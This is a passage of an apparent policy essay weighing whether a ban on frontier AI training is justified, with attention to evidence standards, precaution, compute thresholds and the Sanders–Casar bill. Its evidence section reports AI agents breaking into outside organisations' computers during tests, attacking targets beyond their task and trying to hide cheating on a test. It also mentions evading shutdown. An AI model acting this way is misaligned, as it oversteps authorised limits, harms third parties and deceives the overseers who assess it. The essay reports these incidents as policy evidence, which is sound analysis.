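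Yudkowsky and Soares are largely right that a ban on frontier training runs would place little burden on ordinary people, but this reassurance doesn't extend to the research ban they also defend. The burden of enforcing a ban depends on how easily people can hide what it forbids. Controls on nuclear material hardly touch ordinary life, because few people have any and a reactor is hard to conceal. Drugs are easy to hide, and drug laws have led to millions of searches and filled prisons. Frontier training is currently more like the reactor, because it takes an enormous number of special chips and a great deal of electricity. A research ban would be closer to the drug laws, because research is easier to hide.

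It may also hold only temporarily. They acknowledge that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop if chips and algorithms keep improving. A government that had promised to enforce only an unobtrusive ban would then have to drop the ban or start inspecting laptops. Legislators could guard against this by specifying in the law which searches it allows and requiring inspectors to get a warrant for anything smaller than a data center.

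Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, distrust radical measures for another reason. They compare people who fear the future of AI to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, predicted a crisis and wanted to replace the whole system. Wages rose instead, because markets and elected governments adapted in ways nobody could have planned. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to cope with AI too, although they accept that those institutions may need radical updating.

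This is a good reason not to give a permanent emergency committee control over the future, but a weaker reason to reject a ban on one kind of project. They themselves support free markets with democratic government to fix market failures, and a company that endangers people outside its business dealings is a standard example of such a failure. The mistakes in their history are also ones that people survived and then corrected. The British parliament could pass factory laws after children had lost fingers in the mills, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

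Leaving AI alone might also threaten liberal institutions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that crushes society and a state too weak to govern it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) think that artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, could push a country out of this corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and to replace officials who might refuse an unjust order. Or private groups could become so capable that the government lost its authority over them.

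Bullock and colleagues recommend safeguards and new institutions rather than a ban. But their argument weakens the claim that only a ban puts freedom at risk. A dictator who needs thousands of tax inspectors has to worry that they will refuse orders they think are illegal. He would worry less if software did their work. On this account, a state that stopped everyone, including itself, from building such software would gain power over developers but give up the power to replace its inspectors.

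That holds only if the ban also binds the state. A government that closed Ines's laboratory but continued the same research in its own would control both the inspectors and the machines, and nobody outside could check what it built. Yudkowsky and Soares say the treaties they want would also forbid governments from building superintelligence. A liberal should insist on that clause before agreeing to the rest.

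## How much evidence of danger is enough?

A law against murder needs no study to support it, even in a country that hasn't seen a murder for decades, because any murder wrongs its victim. If a careful developer wrongs nobody, a ban on frontier AI training can't be justified the same way. It rests on the claim that the work is hazardous, and if that claim is false, the state has closed Ines's laboratory without good reason.

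The best-known standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt", applies in court, where a prosecutor has to prove that Ines trained the model. It doesn't apply to legislators deciding whether to forbid such training, and people disagree about how much evidence they need.

### Graver harms need less proof

In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), Joel Feinberg accepted that preventing an "unreasonable risk of harm" to other people is a good reason for a prohibition. He later explained in *Harm to Others* what makes a risk unreasonable. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct that threatens it. Legislators then weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. If the conduct is extremely valuable, Feinberg thought it reasonable to run risks up to the point of "clear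 and present danger".

An ambulance and a street racer may drive through a town at the same speed, with the same chance of hitting a pedestrian. Under Feinberg's rule, the state may stop the racer and let the ambulance through because the ambulance's trip is more valuable. The rule is hard to apply to AI. Extinction is about as grave as a harm can be, so even a small probability of it might be enough to justify a ban, but a technology that could cure diseases is also unusually valuable, which weighs against a ban.

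The rule doesn't specify how much value outweighs how much risk, or how good the evidence for a probability must be. As it stands, engineers' estimate of a 1 per cent chance of an accident, based on decades of records, would count the same as someone's guess of 1 per cent.

### Half a gram of marijuana

Canadian judges set a much lower standard in a case about much smaller dangers. In *R. v. Malmo-Levine; R. v. Caine* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada heard appeals from two men convicted of marijuana offences. Police had caught Victor Caine with a half-smoked joint weighing half a gram. David Malmo-Levine helped run a club that tried to reduce the drug's harms, where police had seized more than 300 grams. Both men argued that the state couldn't threaten people with prison for something so harmless.

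The trial judge in Caine's case agreed with much of this. She found that marijuana had caused no deaths, and she saw no evidence that it did lasting damage to healthy adults who used it occasionally. But she also found that intoxicated users were worse at driving and that roughly 50,000 chronic users faced serious health risks. The Supreme Court found this evidence sufficient and upheld both convictions, although three of the nine judges dissented in Caine's case. The majority held that Parliament didn't have to convince judges that the harm was "serious and substantial". It was up to Parliament to weigh the harm once the evidence showed that it was more than "insignificant or trivial".

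Parliament could also act while scientists still disagreed. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of the case, a reasonable apprehension of harm was enough, even if the harm remained open to debate. Canadian lawyers usually call this a "reasoned apprehension of harm". In his factum, or written argument, Caine accepted that earlier rulings let Parliament criminalise conduct on this basis if it threatened other people or society, but he noted some authority for requiring a "significant" risk.

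A ban on frontier AI training would easily meet this standard. But judges use the standard to determine when to leave a decision to legislators, and it offers little help to a legislator who wants to decide well. The majority said that Parliament was equally free to decriminalise marijuana, and Canada legalised it in 2018.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in the case, argued for a more demanding standard, under which the state would need a reasoned apprehension of serious, substantial or significant harm before imprisoning people who endanger only themselves. It accepted that a lower threshold might be appropriate when others are in danger, as they would be with AI. It seems right to require more evidence for more severe laws. Congress should need less evidence to make companies report their training runs than to ban the runs, and less to ban them for a year than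 to ban them permanently.

### Precaution, and the risks of a ban

Environmental lawyers discuss the same problem under the name of the precautionary principle, which is a family of principles. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They remain free to choose which measures to take. The much stronger Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. If developers had to prove that a catastrophe was impossible, they would face the demand for absolute certainty that the judges in the Kalkar case rejected.

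Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They note that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that it and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI to reduce that risk. Other lawyers dispute how far the principle binds states. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a state might meet this obligation with strict licensing instead of a ban.

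The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, arguing in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it gives no guidance because precautions create risks too. Germany, for example, replaced much of the electricity lost in its nuclear phase-out by burning more fossil fuel. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A government that had to avoid every threat of harm could not have kept its reactors or closed them. A ban on AI might likewise delay a medicine or let a less careful country take the lead.

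Sunstein thought it could make sense for governments to guard against a catastrophe without waiting for proof when nobody can assign probabilities to the worst outcomes. Officials would also have to count what their precautions cost and what new dangers those precautions created.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say more exactly when this is reasonable, using three conditions from Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, some of their options could end in a disaster they can't accept, and they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because someone dying of cancer cares a great deal about what AI might add to the medicine she already has.

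### How many lives would a year's delay cost?

Her interest in a cure deserves some weight, and a simple calculation shows how much that might be. Every number in it is an assumption. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, so that 600,000 more people would die if it were delayed by a year. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive.

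Delay then saves more lives on average than it loses if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 600,000 divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000. A year's delay wouldn't remove the whole risk, though. If it gave safety researchers time to remove a tenth of the risk, the starting risk would have to be more than ten times that figure, or 0.075 per cent, for delay to save lives overall.

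The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Lives that AI would save in a year | Share of the risk that a year's delay removes | Starting risk at which delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | One tenth | 0.075% |
| 600,000 | One hundredth | 0.75% |
| 6 million | One tenth | 0.75% |
| 6 million | One hundredth | 7.5% |

If a ban let a reckless rival take the lead and so increased the danger, it would be unjustified however high the starting risk. This possibility matters more than any row of the table, and it is another reason to prefer a treaty to a national ban.

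### When the probabilities are guesses

Many people refuse to base decisions on calculations like these. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Nobody has a record of past AI extinctions or an accepted theory of how one would happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters' percentages are personal hunches that only look precise.

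A model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne shows how much depends on these hunches. As Vredenburgh (2025) explains in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, they start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider four things that could prevent this: scientists fail to make AI powerful enough, states ban the research, the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy people, or people can reliably detect and disable a dangerous system. Humanity goes extinct only if none of the four happens.

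A legislator deciding whether to support a ban should leave it out and multiply the chances that the other three will fail. If each has an even chance of saving humanity when the others have failed, the risk is 12.5 per cent. If she is 90 per cent confident in each, the risk is 0.1 per cent, just above the break-even point of 0.075 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.0125 per cent, well below that point. On this calculation, she should support a year's delay if she is 90 per cent confident and oppose it if she is 95 per cent confident, but no available evidence could establish which level of confidence is right.

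Enormous stakes make the problem worse. Suppose someone claims that a new kind of battery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and that a year's delay would remove a tenth of that risk. No one can show that the true chance is only 1 in 10 million, and the claim would be enough to justify the delay even if the battery would save 600,000 lives a year. If we also count a trillion future lives that extinction would prevent, a claimed chance of 1 in 100,000 would be enough. A rule that accepted such claims would let anyone who can describe a frightening scenario stop almost any technology.

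The sensible reply is that the size of a possible disaster should count only if there is a credible account of how it would happen, with some support from observation. The battery story does not meet this requirement. The case for danger from AI is stronger because developers can't reliably predict or control how their models behave, but any detailed account of how loss of control would lead to extinction is still largely theoretical.

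Congress will either allow the training runs or forbid them, whether or not anyone does the calculation. A break-even figure is still useful because it shows what each side has to believe. Anyone who opposes a year's delay because it would lead to 600,000 deaths has to think that the risk is below 0.075 per cent, or that delay would hardly reduce it. Sunstein recommends this kind of analysis to officials who can't estimate a probability. The analysis leaves out other objections, such as that most people never consented to the risk.

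### The evidence in late 2026

Until recently, most evidence about loss of control over AI came from theory and laboratory tests. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither company intended its models to attack real organisations.

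These incidents are good evidence that competent companies can't reliably keep their AI systems within the limits they set, but weaker evidence that an AI system will try to seize power. METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. But the argument for a ban doesn't depend on AI systems being hostile, because a much more capable system with an equally mundane goal could do far more damage. The companies also discovered these intrusions and could respond to them, which might not be possible if a system were better at hiding.

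Testers have found similar behaviour under controlled conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for an earlier model was 6 per cent. This is a change for the worse, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

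Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that it would do so by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did. They may therefore have underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, while LeCun has put it below 0.01 per cent.

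LeCun's figure is below the break-even point of 0.075 per cent, and the others are above it. Even the superforecasters' estimate would justify a year's delay, unless AI would save 6 million lives in that year. A person can therefore support a short pause without sharing Hinton's fears, provided she thinks the pause would reduce the risk.

Some sceptics reject the whole discussion as speculation. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one stipulated that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues think such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They want regulators to pay more attention to the harms AI does now and to the power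 of the companies that own it.

Bareis and colleagues' criticism of these papers is fair. A machine doesn't have to be conscious to break into a computer, so a paper that relies on machine consciousness gives legislators no reason for a ban. But a weak literature on a danger isn't evidence that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues also ran their search in September 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face attack, and left out blogs, books and other work without peer review, which they acknowledge dominates the debate.

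The incidents and test results comfortably support a reasoned apprehension of harm. They don't show that a catastrophe is "proven or highly probable", the standard the German judges in the pharmacist's case required the state to meet before closing an occupation to qualified people. Feinberg's rule doesn't require that much proof, because the possible harm is so grave. The evidence better supports a short pause than a permanent ban, since stopping development for a year would lead to fewer deaths than stopping it for thirty, and legislators would know more when the year ended.

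### A five-year pause that is still going

A temporary ban can last much longer than first planned. In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially, with about 56 per cent in favour. Researchers could still run field trials with a permit. The government commissioned a national research programme on the benefits and risks of these crops, and in 2012 its scientists reported finding no special risk to health or the environment. Parliament had already extended the moratorium once by then. It extended the ban again a few months after the report and has renewed it three more times since, most recently until the end of 2030.

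The renewals had some justification. The same programme found that the crops then on the market would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit, and under Feinberg's rule, the state may stop conduct of little value even if it isn't very dangerous. Many consumers didn't want the crops, and many farmers valued being able to advertise their produce as free of genetic modification. But anyone who had supported the moratorium only until scientists knew more about the risks saw it continue after they did. The law set an end date but didn't specify what evidence would end the moratorium, so a reassuring result had no automatic effect.

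A similar law on AI could go wrong in the same way, and the loss would be greater if AI is as useful as its developers hope. It could also fail in the opposite way, by expiring on schedule while the danger was still growing.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states could avoid both mistakes in a treaty that caps training compute. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how an unhappy member may leave. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have little precedent for such conditions.

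He grades several possible conditions for raising the cap, including these:

| Condition for raising the cap | How well it tracks the danger | How easily states can verify it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | The cap may outlast the danger |
| A fixed period passes | Low | High | Companies can prepare for the date and lobby before it |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Experts don't agree on what is enough |
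| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Safety under the cap doesn't show that AI would be safe without it |
| States create a single global AI project | Medium | High | It may need unprecedented cooperation |

The condition that best tracks the danger is the hardest to verify. For example, a government could relax its ban only once an AI system resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours on such attempts and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its ban too early.

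An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. An absence of incidents is also poor evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, because nobody would be allowed to build them while the cap was in force.

Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new international organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could also leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could build a large data center.

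This is better than a bare deadline because someone must say what evidence would be enough. But much depends on what happens if governments agree on nothing. If the cap lapses without agreement, one country that wants to race can end it by refusing every proposal, and if the cap continues, a country that benefits from the halt can prolong it in the same way. The Swiss parliament had to vote for each renewal, which is a reasonable default for a national ban. It would work better if the law also required legislators to publish the evidence for renewing and say which danger they still feared. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has a weaker condition, since it ends when a new department has staff and rules, whether or not anyone has learned to control the technology.

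### Waiting may be a decision

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control, even though it looks like the cautious choice for an unsure legislator. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can control it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that control is expensive and slow.

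Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments might lose all ability to restrain AI. Inspectors can find the huge clusters of chips that companies use for training, but running a finished model takes only a few chips, and the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte of storage. A company that had trained a dangerous model could delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a rival government. Barnett therefore thinks a ban has to come before the dangerous training run.

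Better algorithms shorten the time available. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, in about two years a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24, the draft treaty's limit. At the fast rate, this would happen in about seven months. Barnett thinks some other obstacles, such as the political influence of AI companies, are reversible, but that algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

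Barnett says that nobody may be able to recognise the point of no return in advance. If so, a legislator can never be sure there is still time to wait. This is a strong reason not to demand proof of a catastrophe, since proof might arrive only with the catastrophe. But someone could have made the same argument for a ban in 2016, when AI systems were far too weak to threaten anyone. The argument is persuasive only alongside evidence that dangerous systems are close, and the incidents of 2026 provide some of that evidence.

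The argument best supports measures that keep a later ban possible. Governments could record who owns large numbers of AI chips and keep new chips in data centers that inspectors can visit. Barnett expects the policies he recommends to cost relatively little today. Ines could keep working under these policies, and Congress could repeal them if the danger turned out to be small. By the CCLA's reasoning, the policies need much less evidence than a ban does. They wouldn't be enough if the next training run produced a model that nobody could contain, so a legislator who thinks this is a serious possibility has a reason to support a pause as well.

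## May the law forbid safe projects in order to catch dangerous ones?

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which projects are dangerous, so a legislator who supports a pause has to define the banned projects by something people can recognise, such as the size of a training run. Her rule will therefore also stop some projects that would have hurt nobody.

### Cash reports and a box of tools

Legislatures often forbid harmless conduct in order to catch harmful conduct. Lee and Sarch give the example of money laundering, which is hard to prove because launderers work in secret and mix criminal money with a real business's income. Congress therefore also punishes traders for failing to report large cash payments, a proxy offence that is easier to detect than laundering. Splitting a payment into smaller amounts to avoid the report is a separate crime. A limit on training compute would need a similar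 rule, or a company could evade it by dividing one large training run into several small ones.

A proxy offence can be fairly harmless if an honest trader only has to fill in a form. It is more troubling if it is over-broad, by which Lee and Sarch mean that many of the acts it covers don't deserve its punishment, even after allowing for every defence. Their example is section 57 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to possess something in circumstances that make officials reasonably suspect a terrorist purpose. They imagine Jessica, who has a box of tools that she plans to give her son. She has vague worries about his friends, and he is in fact planning an attack. Jessica could face up to fifteen years in prison, although she never meant to help with an attack. The Act lets her prove that her purpose was innocent, but Lee and Sarch think this is little help to blameless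 people in suspicious circumstances.

On this definition, whether an offence is over-broad depends partly on the punishment. A limit on training compute might be over-broad if breaking it carried a 20-year sentence but acceptable if it carried a modest fine, even if the limit stopped exactly the same people in both cases.

A lighter penalty wouldn't satisfy Ines, though, because she also objects to the ban itself, which closes her project because of what other people's projects might do. Her objection is serious if officials could tell her project from a dangerous one and don't bother to. It is much weaker if nobody can tell them apart, because any rule that let her continue would let the dangerous developers continue too.

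### Outcomes, abilities and inputs

British drink-driving law shows the main ways to draw a line. A drunk driver who kills someone commits a crime because of the outcome. A driver who is unfit to drive because of drink commits a crime even if he gets home safely, but a prosecutor has to prove that drink impaired his ability to drive. That was often difficult, so in 1967 Parliament also made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Some people probably drive well at 85 milligrams, but they still break the law, and few of us think this treats them very unjustly.

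A legislature can choose among similar rules for AI.

| Basis of the rule | Example | When a developer can know that it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Nobody may build AI that escapes human control | After the escape | It applies too late |
| Capability | Nobody may build AI that exceeds humans in most domains | After training and testing, if then | The words are unclear and the tests unreliable |
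| Input | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations | Before training | It stops safe projects and eventually misses dangerous ones |

Outcome rules work for dangerous driving because the police and courts survive the crash and other drivers hear about the sentence. A court could apply a law against losing control of AI only after someone had lost control, and by then there might be no courts left to apply it. The threat of punishment would also do little to deter a developer who was sure her model was safe, and she might cause the disaster.

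Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track plutonium before anyone sets off a bomb. The agency treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make one.

The Sanders–Casar bill is meant to avoid the problem by using a test of whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. The test applies before any disaster, so it is a capability rule, but nobody can safely check for that capability directly. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer or copy itself. Someone then has to judge whether such abilities would together let it overthrow a government.

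### Are today's models superintelligent under the bill?

The bill's other test compares AI with people. Sanders and Casar's first wording covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, and their later wording covered only those that exceed it in most domains. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the AI with.

Suppose testers give a model 100 mental tasks, each from a different domain. The scores in this table are invented.

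| Human comparison | Tasks on which the model does better | Covered by the first wording? | Covered by the later wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Average professional in each field | 40 | Arguably | No |
| Best person in each field | 5 | No | No |

The choice of human for comparison matters more here than the change in wording. Existing chatbots can translate, program and answer exam questions better than most adults, so the "match or exceed" wording plausibly covers them if the law compares them with an average adult. The later wording might cover them too, depending on how one counts domains. A model may outperform that adult in most school subjects and still do badly at much of an ordinary job, such as keeping a project on course for months. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers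 have beaten people at some specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide how broad an advantage is too broad.

The sponsors probably don't mean to compare AI with the average adult. They describe superintelligence as something to prevent, and a judge might read the definition with that purpose in mind. But a criminal law shouldn't leave such an important detail to a judge.

The bill's list of "precursor" abilities is more likely to cover a system that already exists. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Chinese-language news report, lists evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks among the abilities the bill would ban. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out such an attack, and Axios reports they also tried to hide their cheating. If HK01 describes the bill correctly, it might ban those agents.

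That may be what the sponsors want, since Sanders's announcement mentioned the attack. The list is also better drafted than the comparison with humans, because testers can see whether a system ignores an order to shut down. But the list still leaves hard cases. According to Common Dreams, Casar said the bill targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. Some large technology companies already say that AI writes a substantial part of their code, so the bill would need to specify how much human involvement is enough.

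An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI and defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to a summary by Congress Docket, its definition refers to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, so a chatbot that only answered questions would be much less likely to qualify. Sanders could borrow that idea if he revives his bill in January, as TechRadar reports he plans to.

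### Fair notice

People should be able to find out, before they act, whether the law makes their plans a crime. Lawyers call this fair notice. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required builders on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid a range of wages, and nobody could say where a locality ended, but a builder who guessed wrong could go to jail. The court ruled the law too vague to enforce.

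Vague laws also give officials too much power. A regulator who can decide afterwards that a model "exceeds" human performance can excuse a friendly company and prosecute a critic.

But the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it's unclear which fact it makes criminal, not when that fact is hard to establish. Under the Sanders–Casar definition, Ines would have both problems. She wouldn't know which humans to compare her model with, though Congress could mostly fix that by naming tests and scores. She would also face what Ganglani called a forecasting problem, because however Congress wrote the law, she couldn't know before training how well her model would do on those tests.

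If the bill reserves prison for reckless developers, as Tom's Guide reports, it deals with part of the forecasting problem. But HK01 and Tom's Guide report that the bill also forbids possessing or acquiring superintelligence, so a developer who produced it by accident might worry about reporting it. Congress should promise not to prosecute developers who report an accidental breach at once and hand over the system. Otherwise they would have a reason to hide a dangerous model.

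### Working out the size of a training run

A limit on training compute gives much better notice, because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in about two operations to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rough formula:

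Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. These figures roughly match Llama 3 70B, which Meta released for download in April 2024.

Such a run would be more than six times the limit of 10^24 in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, but below the 10^25 thresholds in the Sanders–Casar bill and the European Union's AI Act. The Act allows training above its threshold, but it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer can submit evidence that the model doesn't pose the risks the Act is concerned with. The European Commission can impose the same duties on the developer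 of a model below the threshold if the model has comparable capabilities.

The lower limit could be over-broad. Had it been in force in 2024, it would have stopped Llama 3 70B, which has caused no catastrophe. Scher and colleagues can fairly reply that a training run of the same size today would produce a more capable model.

The formula's result also depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters used for each token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the bill's threshold. Counting all of them gives about 6 × 10^25, which is about six times the threshold. A law should therefore count the operations a developer actually performs and treat the formula only as an estimate.

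### A limit that goes out of date

Better algorithms would quickly weaken this limit, even at the slow rate that Barnett mentions, where the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Scher and colleagues use the same rate. At that rate, the meaning of a 10^24 limit would change as follows.

| Years from now | Operations needed today to match a legal run at the limit | Limit that would hold ability at today's level |
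|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

After five years, a developer could legally build a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train today, probably more than most of the largest runs used in 2025. To prevent this, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^21 operations, less than half the threshold above which the draft now requires approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

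A limit on training also does not cover improvements made after training. Some models do better when they use more computing power on each question, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken their plan.

Legislators can allow the threshold to be adjusted, but they have to decide whom to trust with adjusting it. The Standard reports that under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust it every year. The 2025 Senate bill sets a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Congress Docket reports that Congress would have to approve a replacement definition. An annual adjustment keeps up with the technology better, but it lets one official decide which companies may work. Congress could reduce that power by setting a range for the threshold and requiring the department to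 publish its reasons several months before a change.

### The case for a blunt rule

A fixed number still has advantages. A company can check whether a run is legal before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars. Inspectors can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they ran, without understanding the model. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations at a typical speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large data centers and leave small ones alone.

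A number also leaves officials less room for favouritism, since it is hard to claim that 10^26 is less than 10^25.

The best argument for a blunt rule in a treaty is that it reassures rivals. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would believe the other's claim that a huge training run was harmless, but both could check whether the chips were running. Even if Ines is right about her model, exempting her might lead another country to suspect the United States of cheating and resume its own dangerous work.

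But a ban on owning any computer would also be predictable and easy to enforce, and nobody would think it justified. A proxy must also track the danger reasonably well. Training compute does this only roughly, since a large model that predicts the weather poses much less danger of a takeover than a general-purpose model of the same size. A reckless company could also train up to the compute limit and then use the most dangerous methods it knew.

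Scher and colleagues try to forbid fewer safe projects by exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars and letting inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. These changes are sensible, but they require some of the official judgment that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. For example, a company would have a reason to describe its general-purpose model as a driving system, and officials would have to decide whether that description was accurate.

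Some blunt rules have no good defence. According to The Standard, the Sanders–Casar pause would forbid companies to train new covered systems or to modify or fine-tune existing ones. Taken literally, this would stop a company from repairing a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people already use. The sponsors want a new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but the pause would begin before the department was ready. Congress should let an existing agency approve urgent repairs in the meantime.

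### When would a permit be enough?

A permit like the one Rhea ignored would resolve much of Ines's complaint if officials could tell safe projects from dangerous ones well enough.

Suppose 1,000 companies want to train models, and 10 of the projects are dangerous. A test catches nine of the ten but also wrongly fails 99 of the 990 safe ones. A permit system based on this test would let 891 safe projects and one dangerous project go ahead, while a ban would stop all 1,000. If the dangerous project would at worst poison a river, the permit system is probably better, because the company could pay for the damage and the 891 safe projects could proceed. If the dangerous project would kill everyone, a test that misses one in ten is not nearly good enough.

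A permit resolves the complaint when the test's mistakes are tolerable, which depends on how bad a dangerous project would be if the test missed it. The developer must also be able to get the permit in practice, so the regulator should publish the standard, decide by a deadline and allow an appeal. The developer should have to apply before the run, because letting her prove at trial that her model had been safe would encourage overconfident developers to take the risk.

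These conditions support different rules for different projects. A laboratory that plans to train a large weather-prediction model can show what data it will use and how little else the model could do, so a compute limit should exempt it from the start. Ines's general-purpose model is harder to approve because its possible uses are so varied. She may have strong evidence that it is safe, but until a regulator can check such evidence, exempting her would in practice mean exempting anyone who sounded equally sure.

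## What penalties can such a ban carry?

Congress has to decide in advance what happens when somebody breaks the ban. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Ines could get up to 20 years in prison for a training run that hurt nobody. A judge could instead order her to switch off her chips, or an agency could fine her employer, and neither would have to show that she deserved it.

### Prison condemns people

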